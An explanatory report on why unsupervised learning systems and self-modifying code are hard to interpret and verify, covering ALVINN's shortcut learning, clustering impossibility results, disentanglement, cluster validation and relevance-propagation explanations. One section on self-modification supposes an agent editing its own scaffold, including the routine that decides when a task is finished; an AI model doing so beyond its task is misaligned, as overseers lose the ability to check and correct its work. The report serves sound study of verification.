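# Interpreting and Checking Unsupervised Learning Systems and Self-Modifying Code

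## What makes a system a black box

A system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why it produced a given output. The term is most often used for neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Unsupervised learning systems and self-modifying code are especially hard to check. Unsupervised systems learn from data that isn't labeled with correct answers, so an inspector has nothing to compare an output against. Self-modifying code changes its own instructions, so the program an inspector reads may not be the one that runs later.

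### The network that steered by the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a computer to drive. He would steer for a few minutes while the computer recorded the camera view and how he turned the wheel, then let it steer by itself. This seemed to go well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounted 25 years later.

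His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was tiny by present standards. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the design. Software shrinks the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, giving 960 numbers. Each number goes to all five units of a middle, "hidden" layer, and each hidden unit connects to 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers the next, and ALVINN had fewer than 5,000 of them. To process an image, a hidden unit multiplies each pixel by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The numbers computed this way are the network's activations, which change with each image, while the weights stay fixed once training has stopped.

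Training sets the weights through a method called back-propagation. It repeatedly compares the network's steering with the driver's, calculates which way each weight must change to shrink the difference, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

Pomerleau needed a good deal of laboratory testing to find out why the run ended at the bridge, after about four miles. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), shows the network's weights as a picture. The heavy ones are in the upper corners of the image, at the edges of the scene, while the centre and bottom count for little. He had trained the network on less than two miles of highway, with grass along the left side the whole way. In the shrunken image that grass was a dark triangle, and its size was a good guide to steering. The bigger the triangle, the further left the vehicle had drifted and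 the more it needed to turn right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass.

Before the bridge, the network had often swerved towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were against the background, but the swerves were slight and the safety driver let the run continue. Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have cured the problem. Grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so a network that uses it can have a lower total error than one that ignores it, even if it does badly on a handful of bridges. He first tried adding random noise to the training images, but this made matters worse because the noise hid the fine lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact. He succeeded by altering three out of every four training images, adding a false object or changing a real one, mostly near the upper corners, so that the roadside was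 no longer a dependable guide. The retrained network relied mainly on the painted line at the left of the lane. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the width of the road disrupted its steering.

Another ALVINN network had a problem similar to the one with the grass. It learned to follow a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when driving the other way, with the ditch on the left.

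Pomerleau could analyse his own neural network because it had only a few thousand weights, and they happened to line up with the pixels of a road, so a picture of the weights was recognisable. He concluded, optimistically, that neural networks are "not just black boxes", since people can analyse what goes on inside them.

### Three reasons why people cannot see inside

People call systems black boxes for largely unrelated reasons. One is secrecy, when a company keeps its code or weights private and outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. Disclosure through a regulator, a court or a voluntary release solves this problem.

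A system can be fully public and still be a black box to readers who lack the training to understand it. For example, a definition in a formal mathematical language may be incomprehensible to almost everyone, even if it is only a few lines long. Readers can solve this by learning the language or finding someone who knows it.

The obstacle that matters most for what follows is that the computation is too large to follow, even for an expert who can see all the numbers. A trained network spreads what it has learned over many connections, much as a brain seems to. "Where is the first digit of your phone number stored in your brain?" the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi asked in Scientific American, and he guessed that it was in a bunch of synapses. Publishing the weights of a large language model ends the secrecy but leaves the reader with billions of numbers. With enough patience, one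 could write out every multiplication that led to one output, but even that complete and correct record would not give anybody a usable reason for the output.

### Knowing why and knowing whether

An interpretation explains, in terms a person understands, why a system gave an output, for example, "It turned because the dark triangle grew." Verification establishes that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. It requires either a proof or a check of every case. Testing covers only some cases, so any conclusion about the rest is an inference.

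A person can be sure of something without understanding it, as a recent piece of mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A small program called the kernel compares every step with a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of how the proof was found.

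A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) described an archive of 175,187 files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. At that point, Maier wrote, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared within the week, so this may change, but for those days at least, mathematicians knew that the statement was true without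 being able to say why. People did have to understand the specification, because someone had to read the formal statement and judge whether it meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

A short program shows the opposite case. It starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then does the same to the result. From 5 it goes to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. These rules explain every number in any run, so interpretation is complete. If the specification is that the program reaches 1 from every starting number, then the claim that it meets the specification is the Collatz conjecture, which ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems, lists as open. A September 2026 manuscript on the site contains a Lean-checked result that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but this does not prove that all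 of them reach 1. Testing more starting numbers can turn up a counterexample but can never prove the conjecture.

Pomerleau's retrained network is like the Collatz program in this respect. He could identify the lane line as its main guide, but he had no guarantee of how it would steer on the next road. He could not have obtained one by testing every possible image, because even if each of the 960 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2<sup>960</sup> images, a number with 289 digits. More basically, nobody knows how to write "steer correctly" as a precise statement about 960 pixels, so he had to use a looser standard.

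### Labels as a rough specification

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label, which is the right answer or at least an answer that someone is willing to treat as right. For ALVINN, the label on each image was the direction in which a person was steering at that moment.

A single label specifies only the desired output for one input. A large set of labels amounts to a specification by example, and a developer can hold some examples back from training to measure how often the system meets it. Pomerleau did this with 180 test images. The steering error of his original highway network more than doubled on the 32 images that contained a guardrail, which suggested that it might also have trouble on bridges.

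Labels are a rough specification. They cover only the situations that somebody recorded, and the people who supply them make mistakes. Pomerleau remarked that a human driver is not always attentive and occasionally steers wrongly. Labels also don't specify the reason for an answer. Steering by the grass matched the driver's steering along the whole training road, so it was correct by the only standard available in training.

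Unsupervised learning is learning from data without labels that give the right answer, either because labels cost too much or because nobody knows the answer yet. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) mentions the discovery of new cancer subtypes as one of unsupervised learning's successes. No doctor could have labelled those tumours beforehand. Factory inspection is a more everyday use. Defects are rare and varied, so developers train a system only on pictures of products without defects. The system then gives each new item an anomaly score, a number for how much the item differs from the training examples.

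This report uses "unsupervised" to include self-supervised learning, the method by which many large models learn. In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. For example, a developer hides the next word of a text and trains the model to predict it. The hidden word is in a sense a label, but people seldom want the model for this prediction task. They want the representation it learns, which is the list of numbers into which the trained model turns an input, because they can build other systems on top of it. There are no correct answers against which to check the representation.

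After training, a developer can apply the representation to a labelled task, such as sorting chest X-rays, and count the errors. This tests only one use of the representation, and the result can mislead even for that use. Kauffmann and colleagues found that unsupervised models often give right outputs for wrong reasons, which is known as the Clever Hans effect, and that common evaluation methods fail to detect it. Pomerleau's network put one vehicle at risk by relying on grass, but a flaw in a widely used representation can pass into every system that developers build on it.

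### When the system changes itself

So far the thing under inspection has at least held still. Many systems do not, and it matters which part of them changes.

The lowest level is machine instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out one after another. Computers ordinarily keep these in the same memory as data, so a program can overwrite them if the machine allows it. Suppose the instruction at address 100 adds 1 to a counter, but another instruction replaces it with "add 2" before it runs. A listing made before the program started would correctly show "add 1" at that address, but the program would never execute it. Self-modifying code in this sense is any program that creates or changes instructions that it then runs. Ordinary software such as web browsers does this routinely, turning the scripts on a page into new machine code and executing it.

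The scaffold is a level higher up. It consists of the ordinary code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit its own scaffold. It might reword its standing instructions, add a tool, or change the routine that determines when a task is finished. Self-rewriting agents work at this level. Their behaviour can change a great deal even if the model's weights stay the same.

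The weights themselves may also change through further training. While Pomerleau drove, the computers on board updated ALVINN's weights about every two and a half seconds for roughly four minutes. The program's source code did not change in that time. This counts as self-modification if the system includes all the vehicle's computers, which together ran the training, but not if it includes only the network.

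At any of these levels, a correct finding about one version can be worthless for its successor. Pomerleau's two highway networks had the same design and were trained on the same sequence of images, except for the objects he had added or altered, yet one steered by the roadside and the other by the lane line. Pomerleau (1989) had earlier reported in *ALVINN* that the learned representation "differs dramatically" with the conditions of training. In his case the change was for the better, but a sound network could as easily pick up a bad habit from further training after it had been inspected. A small edit can also be unsafe, since changing a single instruction can make a program subtract where it used to add.

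One response to self-modification is to inspect each new version of the system, if changes come slowly enough. The other is to show that some property holds for every version the system could turn itself into. This usually requires a trusted core that the system is not allowed to change. The second approach is limited because no general procedure can determine, for all possible programs, whether such a property holds.

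Two questions are worth separating for a system that learned from unlabeled data or that rewrites its own code. The first is what people can know about why it made a decision. The second is what they can know about whether its decisions are right, both now and after its next change.

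## Why a clustering or a learned representation has no single right answer

In much of unsupervised learning, there is no single right answer, written down or not, against which to check a system's decisions. Two people can apply sensible methods to the same data and get different results, and the data won't determine which of them is right. The simplest example is clustering, the task of sorting items into groups whose members resemble one another.

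### Four points and a change of unit

K-means is probably the best-known clustering method. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k starting centres, often at random. It then assigns each data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that these steps reduce the average squared distance from each point to its centre. The sums below skip the averaging, since dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is smallest.

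The points (0,0), (0,3), (2,0) and (2,3) are the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high. The goal is to split them into two clusters with the smallest sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. Splitting by height puts the bottom pair in one cluster and the top pair in the other. The centres are (1,0) and (1,3), every point is 1 away from its centre, and the sum is 4 × 1² = 4. Splitting by width separates the left pair from the right pair. The centres are (0,1.5) and (2,1.5), every point is 1.5 away from its centre, and the sum is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The five other possible splits also have sums above 4, so splitting by height is best by this measure.

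K-means can still miss the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from points to their centres. If the centres start at (0,1.5) and (2,1.5), each is already the average of the points nearest to it, so the program stops immediately with a total of 9.

If the first coordinate was in centimetres and a colleague re-enters it in millimetres, the points become (0,0), (0,3), (20,0) and (20,3). The squared distances to the group centres now total 4 × 10² = 400 when we split by height, but still 9 when we split by width. The better split has changed from height to width, although the four objects are the same. Analysts often guard against this by rescaling every measurement to the same spread, but here that turns the rectangle into a square, and the two groupings tie. Someone has to decide how much a difference in width should count against a difference in height, because the points don't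 determine this.

### Three reasonable rules that conflict

Perhaps k-means is just a poor method, and a better one would give the right groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg approached the matter by asking what rules any clustering method should obey. A method, for this purpose, is a function that takes the distances between all pairs of points and returns a division into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three rules:

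- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible grouping, there are some distances that make the method return it.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart or stay put, the grouping doesn't change.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can obey all three rules. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) notes that the first two conflict even with only two points. Two points have a single distance between them, and scale invariance requires the same clustering whatever that distance is, so the method can't group the points together at one distance and separate them at another.

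In general, richness means there is a table of distances, A, for which the method puts all the points in one group, and a table, B, for which it returns some other grouping. We can shrink all the distances in B by the same factor until each is smaller than the matching distance in A. By scale invariance, the method must still return B's grouping. But moving the points in A's single group closer together can produce the same shrunken table, so by consistency the method must return a single group, which is a contradiction.

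K-means avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy richness, among other properties. If the user asks for two clusters, it cannot return three, whatever the distances between the points.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David replied that the trouble came from how Kleinberg had set up the problem, because his consistency rule is too strict. In their example, the data start out in six good clusters. The distances then change only in ways the rule allows, until grouping the points into three clusters looks better than keeping the six, but a consistent method must still return the six.

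One proposal applies the rules to a quality score, a function that takes the data and a grouping and returns a number for how good the grouping is. Consistency then requires only that a grouping's score not get worse when its groups are made tighter and moved farther apart. Another grouping's score may improve more and overtake it. In this form the rules are compatible with one another and with a fourth rule, that the names of the points must not affect the score.

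This answers the claim that no theory of clustering is possible, but it doesn't produce a single right grouping. One of the scores, the weakest link, is the longest hop needed to travel between points in the same group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better. On the four points, the split by height scores 2/3 and the split by width scores 3/2. After the change to millimetres, they score 20/3 and 3/20, so the better split changes, as it did with k-means. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this because it covers only changes that multiply every distance by the same factor.

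Reasonable standards can rank clusterings differently even when the units are fixed. For example, two parallel rows of 20 points, with neighbours 1 apart and the rows 3 apart, can be split into the two rows or into left and right halves. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres, which is 1,330 for the rows and 420 for the halves, so the halves are better by this standard. The weakest-link measure divides the largest gap that must be crossed to connect points within a cluster by the smallest distance between clusters. Lower is again better, and the rows score 1/3 while the halves score 3. Somebody tracing two roads in an aerial photograph wants the rows, while somebody choosing sites for two depots probably wants the halves.

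Another option is to return a hierarchy, with small groups nested inside larger ones, so that a new subgroup can appear without displacing the group around it. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that versions of Kleinberg's rules adapted to hierarchies are compatible. However, uncountably many methods obey these rules, and no single method finds all the detail that the others do. The methods in any finite collection all find the groups that are sufficiently well separated from everything else, so those groups are safer findings than finer distinctions.

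### The same pictures from different factors

A clustering assigns each item to a group, while a learned representation describes each item with a list of numbers, and people would like each number to stand for something. Suppose pictures of a cup vary in only two ways, the cup's position and the brightness of the light. The ideal representation would have one number for position and one for brightness, and researchers call such a representation "disentangled". Hidden factors like these are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as their order.

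Let z₁ be the position and z₂ the brightness, and let them vary independently, each following the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many pairs is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

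Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the cloud looks the same as before, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Anyone who has u₁ and u₂ can calculate z₁ and z₂ and draw the same picture. A model based on the u's therefore produces the same pictures, equally often, as a model based on the z's. But in the u model, raising u₁ alone both moves the cup and brightens the room. Other angles work as well as 45 degrees, so infinitely many pairs of factors fit, and collecting more pictures doesn't help choose among them.

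Round clouds are a special case. If each factor is spread evenly between two limits, the cloud is a square, and rotating it makes a visible difference. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to recover independent factors, up to order and scale, when each observation is a weighted sum of them and no more than one is Gaussian. This guarantee doesn't hold for more complicated mixtures, such as the way position and brightness combine in a camera image.

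Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a strong version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. One such transformation for the square stretches each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotates the resulting round cloud, then undoes the stretching. The points fill the square evenly again, but each new factor is a mixture of both old ones.

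The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures whose true factors they knew. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from them. On average, the choice among six methods explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and main setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

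A user without labels would need some way to pick out the good runs, and the team found no reliable one. They took settings that had scored well on one data set and measure and applied them to a different data set and measure. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 54.9% of trials, which is only slightly better than chance. Newer methods may do better, since the experiment covered 2018 methods on toy images, but the theorem holds for any method that relies on the observations alone.

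### What it takes to recover the factors

The theorem applies when nothing restricts the factors or how they produce the data. According to *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), restoring identifiability requires restricting the mixing, the distribution of the factors, or both.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) does this with an auxiliary variable, which is something else known about each observation, such as when it was made or under which experimental condition. The factors must be independent given this variable, but their distributions must change with it. Suppose the cup pictures come from a morning and an afternoon. In the morning both factors have variance 1, so the 45-degree rotation is undetectable. In the afternoon the cup moves around more, so z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of u₁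 and u₂ is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the rotation can be detected. It would still be undetectable if both variances had grown equally.

The auxiliary variable supplies some of the information that a label would. The early guarantees also assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that practitioners could not use them to judge how much data was enough.

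In self-supervised learning, the extra information can come from time. LeJEPA, for example, takes two views of the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames, and trains a network to give them similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a world whose factors are themselves Gaussian and drift randomly. If each factor has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, a representation that is linear in the factors keeps that correlation, while a quadratic part has only 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic part 0.9³ = 0.73. Training rewards similarity, so nonlinear distortions score worse, and the best representation is a rotation or mirror image of the true factors. The paper considers only worlds with independent factors and additive noise, and among these only Gaussian ones give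 this guarantee.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) remove the remaining rotation, the one that mixed the cup with the light, in *DSReg* by looking at which observed variables each factor affects. If position affects one set of variables and colour another, a rotated factor that mixes them affects both sets, so the method searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. They proved that this recovers every factor, up to sign and order, provided no two factors affect exactly the same set and the effects don't cancel out. This condition is mild but can fail. If a cup can appear anywhere in the frame, its position and the lighting both affect every pixel at one time or another, so the method could not separate them using raw pixels.

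Other results trade one assumption for another. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) needs no auxiliary data, but requires that each factor change the observation in a direction perpendicular to the changes the others make. The impossibility result covers data with no such restriction, so this case falls outside it, although the paper presents it as a challenge to that result. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) shows that even supervised training generally fails to identify the factors if the representation has fewer dimensions than there are factors. Further assumptions, such as only a few factors being active at a time, can make the factors identifiable. In practice, people seldom know how many factors there are.

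Theory of this kind can still be useful on real data. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to the representation of a network trained on microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratories or batches can obscure biological differences. They then trained a classifier to tell genetically altered cells from normal ones and tested it on plates it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the chance of ranking an altered sample above a normal one rose from 0.663 to 0.690 when they standardised the representation, and to 0.705 with ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679, so the modest gain does depend on choosing the right axes.

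Nelson and colleagues also distinguish between learning the same representation on every training run and learning one that matches the true factors. Neither is guaranteed, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features in the same language model.

It is also hard to check whether a representation matches the true factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures on artificial representations. One measure gave scores of up to 0.97 to representations that badly mixed the factors, because the true factors were correlated. Another reported perfect separation when the representation had lost nine of the ten factors. They also describe a circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage all vary. Physical laws relate the four, so a suitable pair, such as temperature and current, determines the other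 two. A list of two factors and a list of four are therefore equally valid, and the choice depends on what somebody wants to do with the circuit.

### What the usual checks can establish

Most people who cluster real data have no true groups to compare their results with, so they use scores calculated from the data alone. A common one is the silhouette. For each point, a is its average distance to the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette is the average score over all points, which lies between −1 and 1.

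For the four points in centimetres, the split by height has a silhouette score of 0.39 and the split by width has a score of −0.07. In millimetres, the split by width scores 0.85, which most analysts would consider excellent. A high silhouette score shows that the groups are compact and separate under the chosen distances, but not that those distances measure anything relevant.

Even a respectable score does not show that the data contain groups, since most clustering programs will divide up any data. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) re-examined an earlier team's report of four subtypes of depression based on brain scans. Dinga and colleagues followed the same procedure with 187 people who had depression or anxiety, and the silhouette score was highest, at 0.34, for three clusters. They then clustered artificial samples of the same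 size drawn from a single Gaussian cloud, which contains no groups. About 19% of these samples scored as well as the patients. Leaving out a single patient also changed the clusters.

This means that a score of 0.34 was no evidence for three groups. Depression may still have subtypes, and the patients differed from those in the original study, with many only mildly ill. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* reached a similar conclusion by varying the analysis. The number of clusters was inconsistent, and many choices of method produced clusters even from data without structure.

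Comparing a clustering's score with scores on structureless data is a useful but limited test. If the score is better than those for nearly all samples drawn from a single Gaussian cloud, the data probably didn't come from such a cloud, but they could still have come from a single cloud that is lopsided or curved.

An analyst can also check stability by clustering many random subsamples and measuring how much the clusterings disagree after matching their labels as well as possible. Disagreement tends to grow with the number of clusters even in data without groups, so von Luxburg recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing by the disagreement found in such data.

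A completely unstable clustering isn't worth keeping, but a stable one can be wrong. Suppose each corner of the original rectangle becomes a tight cloud of a thousand points, so that there are four obvious groups, but k-means is asked for two. A version that always finds the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from points to their cluster centres will split the data by height on practically every subsample. Von Luxburg gives the general theorem that, with enough data, this idealised k-means is perfectly stable whenever a single grouping minimises that total, whether or not the number of clusters is correct. If the rectangle were a square, splitting by height and splitting by width would tie, and the answer would vary from sample to sample. Stability here depends on the symmetry of the data, which has little to do with how many groups there are.

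Ordinary k-means, which starts from random centres, can be more informative. For example, with two well-separated groups and three centres, it splits one group in about half of its runs and the other group in the rest. This instability is a reasonable sign that three clusters are too many.

Some clusterings pass all these checks. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* reports clusters of patients that beat both a Gaussian cloud and shuffled data, and that stayed much the same when a fifth of the participants were left out. These results held in a second set of patients. But the divisions into two clusters and into three both passed, so the checks alone couldn't show how many kinds of patient there were.

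A clustering that passes these checks can still mean something different from what its user thinks. Dinga and colleagues warn that clusters in biological data may reflect brain size, body type or ancestry instead of illness. Suppose that half the patients in a study were scanned at one hospital and half at another, on slightly different machines. The program might group patients by machine. The silhouette could be high, a single Gaussian cloud would fit badly, and both subsamples and new patients from the same hospitals would give the same two groups. A doctor who took these groups for two kinds of depression would be wrong, and no score calculated from the scans alone would reveal the mistake.

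*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* tested for this directly by comparing the clusters across scanners, ages and genders. Such a test works only for recorded variables, and Nelson and colleagues note that biologists can almost never measure every source of variation between batches. For unrecorded variables, the best remaining clue is which measurements determined each patient's group.

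## Explaining clusters, similarities and anomalies

An analyst who wants to know which measurements put a patient in a cluster can replace the clustering with a simpler one whose rules a person can read. Or the analyst can keep the original system and calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Calculating contributions also works for systems that score how similar two pictures are or how unusual a product looks.

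### Clusters defined by a few thresholds

The boundary between two k-means clusters can depend on every measurement at once, which makes it hard to explain why a data point is in one cluster rather than the other. If a supermarket clusters its customers, for example, one customer might be in cluster 3 because a weighted sum of her age, weekly spending, distance from the shop and forty other numbers is above some value.

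*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing the clusters with a threshold tree. At each branching point, the tree compares one measurement with a fixed number, for example weekly spending with £50. Customers above the threshold go down one branch and the rest go down the other, and either branch may lead to another comparison. Each end point of the tree is one cluster. With k clusters, at most k − 1 comparisons explain any customer's assignment, however many measurements there are.

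Their algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering with k centres. For each threshold with at least one centre on each side, it counts the points that the threshold would separate from their own centre. It makes the cut with the fewest such mistakes, then repeats the procedure on each side until every part contains a single centre.

Standard programs for building decision trees can do far worse than the algorithm that counts mistakes. Suppose 500 points lie very close to (−2, 0), another 500 lie very close to (2, 0), and two outliers lie at (−2, 100) and (2, 100). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers, with a total squared distance of about 8. The program ID3 would first separate the large groups because this sorts the most points, but the same cut also separates the outliers. With only three clusters allowed, one outlier must then share a cluster with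 a large group, and the total rises to about 9,980. The mistake-counting algorithm first cuts by height, which makes no mistakes, and then separates the large groups. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) found that CART, a related standard program, also does badly on real data.

Even the best tree usually has a larger total distance than the best unrestricted clustering, because each cut can use only one measurement. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio of these two totals. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single threshold can always keep the k-means total within 4 times the best possible. For k-medians, which adds up the differences in each measurement without squaring them, the factor is 2. For larger numbers of clusters k, they proved upper limits that grow in proportion to k² for k-means and to k for k-medians.

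*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) gives much tighter limits. For k-medians, a program can choose cuts at random from those that separate centres. On average, the total distance from points to their centres is then at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) times that of the original clustering. This factor is 2.5 for three clusters, 3.83 for ten and 6.18 for a hundred.

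A simple case shows where the sum comes from. A data point lies at the origin, with its own centre 1 unit away and k − 1 other centres a large distance D away, and every centre is on a different axis. A random cut is more likely to fall on a long axis than on a short one, so the chance that the first cut is bad, meaning that it separates the point from its own centre, is only about 1/((k − 1)D). Otherwise the cut separates off one of the distant centres, and the chance of a bad cut next time is about 1/((k − 2)D), and so on up to 1/D. A bad cut leaves the point with a centre D away, so the Ds cancel and the expected extra distance is 1/(k − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse for this program. They also constructed data on which every tree has a total close to ln k times the best, so no other method can improve much on random cuts when k is large.

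Algorithmist, an AI research agent, has since proved that the same k-medians limit can be achieved without randomness if the number of clusters or measurements is fixed, as Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*. Requiring an explainable clustering increases error more for k-means, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

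These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good trees. A tree can also only be as good as the clustering it approximates. K-means fails to separate two interlocking crescents, for example, so a tree based on k-means fails too. Argov and Wagner avoid this with a method that fits a tree to any clustering, even one without centres. They also note that trees with slanted cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but a slanted cut uses a weighted sum of measurements, which the tree was supposed to replace.

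A threshold tree gives a completely faithful explanation of its own clusters, because its comparisons define them. It explains the original clusters only to the extent that the two sets of clusters agree. It also doesn't show whether the clusters matter. For patients scanned at two hospitals, the tree might consist of a single threshold on image brightness. A doctor could at least see this and ask whether the scanners caused the split.

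### Passing an output back through the layers

A threshold is useful as an explanation only if the measurement means something to people. Knowing that pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6 doesn't help anyone understand a result, so people who work with images usually calculate how much each part of the image contributed to the result instead.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output, such as an anomaly score, and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. Suppose that a unit's weighted sum is 4, with +6 coming from one unit below it and −2 from another. In its plainest form, LRP divides the upper unit's relevance in the same proportions. If that relevance is 4, the lower units receive 6 and −2. In general, unit j receives from unit k

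R<sub>j←k</sub> = (a<sub>j</sub>w<sub>jk</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ik</sub>) × R<sub>k</sub>,

where a<sub>j</sub> is the activation of unit j, w<sub>jk</sub> is the weight on the connection between them, R<sub>k</sub> is the relevance of unit k, and the sum runs over all units that feed into k. Unit j's own relevance is the total it receives from the layer above. A heatmap then shows the relevance of each pixel as a colour.

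The plain form gives noisy results in deep networks, so practitioners often give extra weight to positive contributions. For contributions of +6 and −2, doubling the positive one gives +12 and −2, which changes their shares from 6 and −2 to 4.8 and −0.8. Both pairs of shares add up to 4. In suitable networks, the pixel scores add up to the output whatever the weighting, so a correct total is no evidence that the output has been divided correctly among the pixels.

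### Why two pictures count as similar

Many uses of a representation depend on how similar it makes two inputs. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which extends LRP to similarity scores. BiLRP applies to dot products, a common measure of similarity that multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results.

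The simplest case uses the inputs themselves as representations. The similarity of (3,1) and (2,0) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, all of which comes from the first feature because the second item has none of the second feature.

Networks usually mix features, however. Suppose a network turns each input (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The items (3,1) and (2,0) become (4,1) and (2,0), and their similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8. Since the 4 is 3 + 1, the product 4 × 2 is the sum of 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 2 = 2. The 6 comes from matching the two items' first features, as before. The 2 comes from matching the first item's second feature with the second item's first feature. BiLRP therefore scores every pair of features, one from each item.

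For a deep network, BiLRP applies LRP to each entry of the representation, once for each picture. For each pair of pixels, one from each picture, it multiplies their relevances for each entry and adds up the products over all the entries. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion such pairs, so the software groups pixels into patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most.

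Explanations are hard to test because nobody knows the right one for most networks. Eberle and colleagues therefore built a test case where the right explanation was known. They wrote a program that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and trained a network until it gave practically the same outputs as the program. BiLRP's scores came closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. This is good evidence that BiLRP can find the inputs that matter, though the task was much simpler than comparing photographs.

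They also used BiLRP to predict how well a representation would work. They compared pictures of faces at two layers of a network trained to classify objects. At the last layer before the classifier, the similarity came from just the eyes or the nose, while at an earlier layer it came from more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost useful detail. On a test with 605 people, classifiers using the earlier layer identified 62% of faces correctly, compared with 19% for the last layer.

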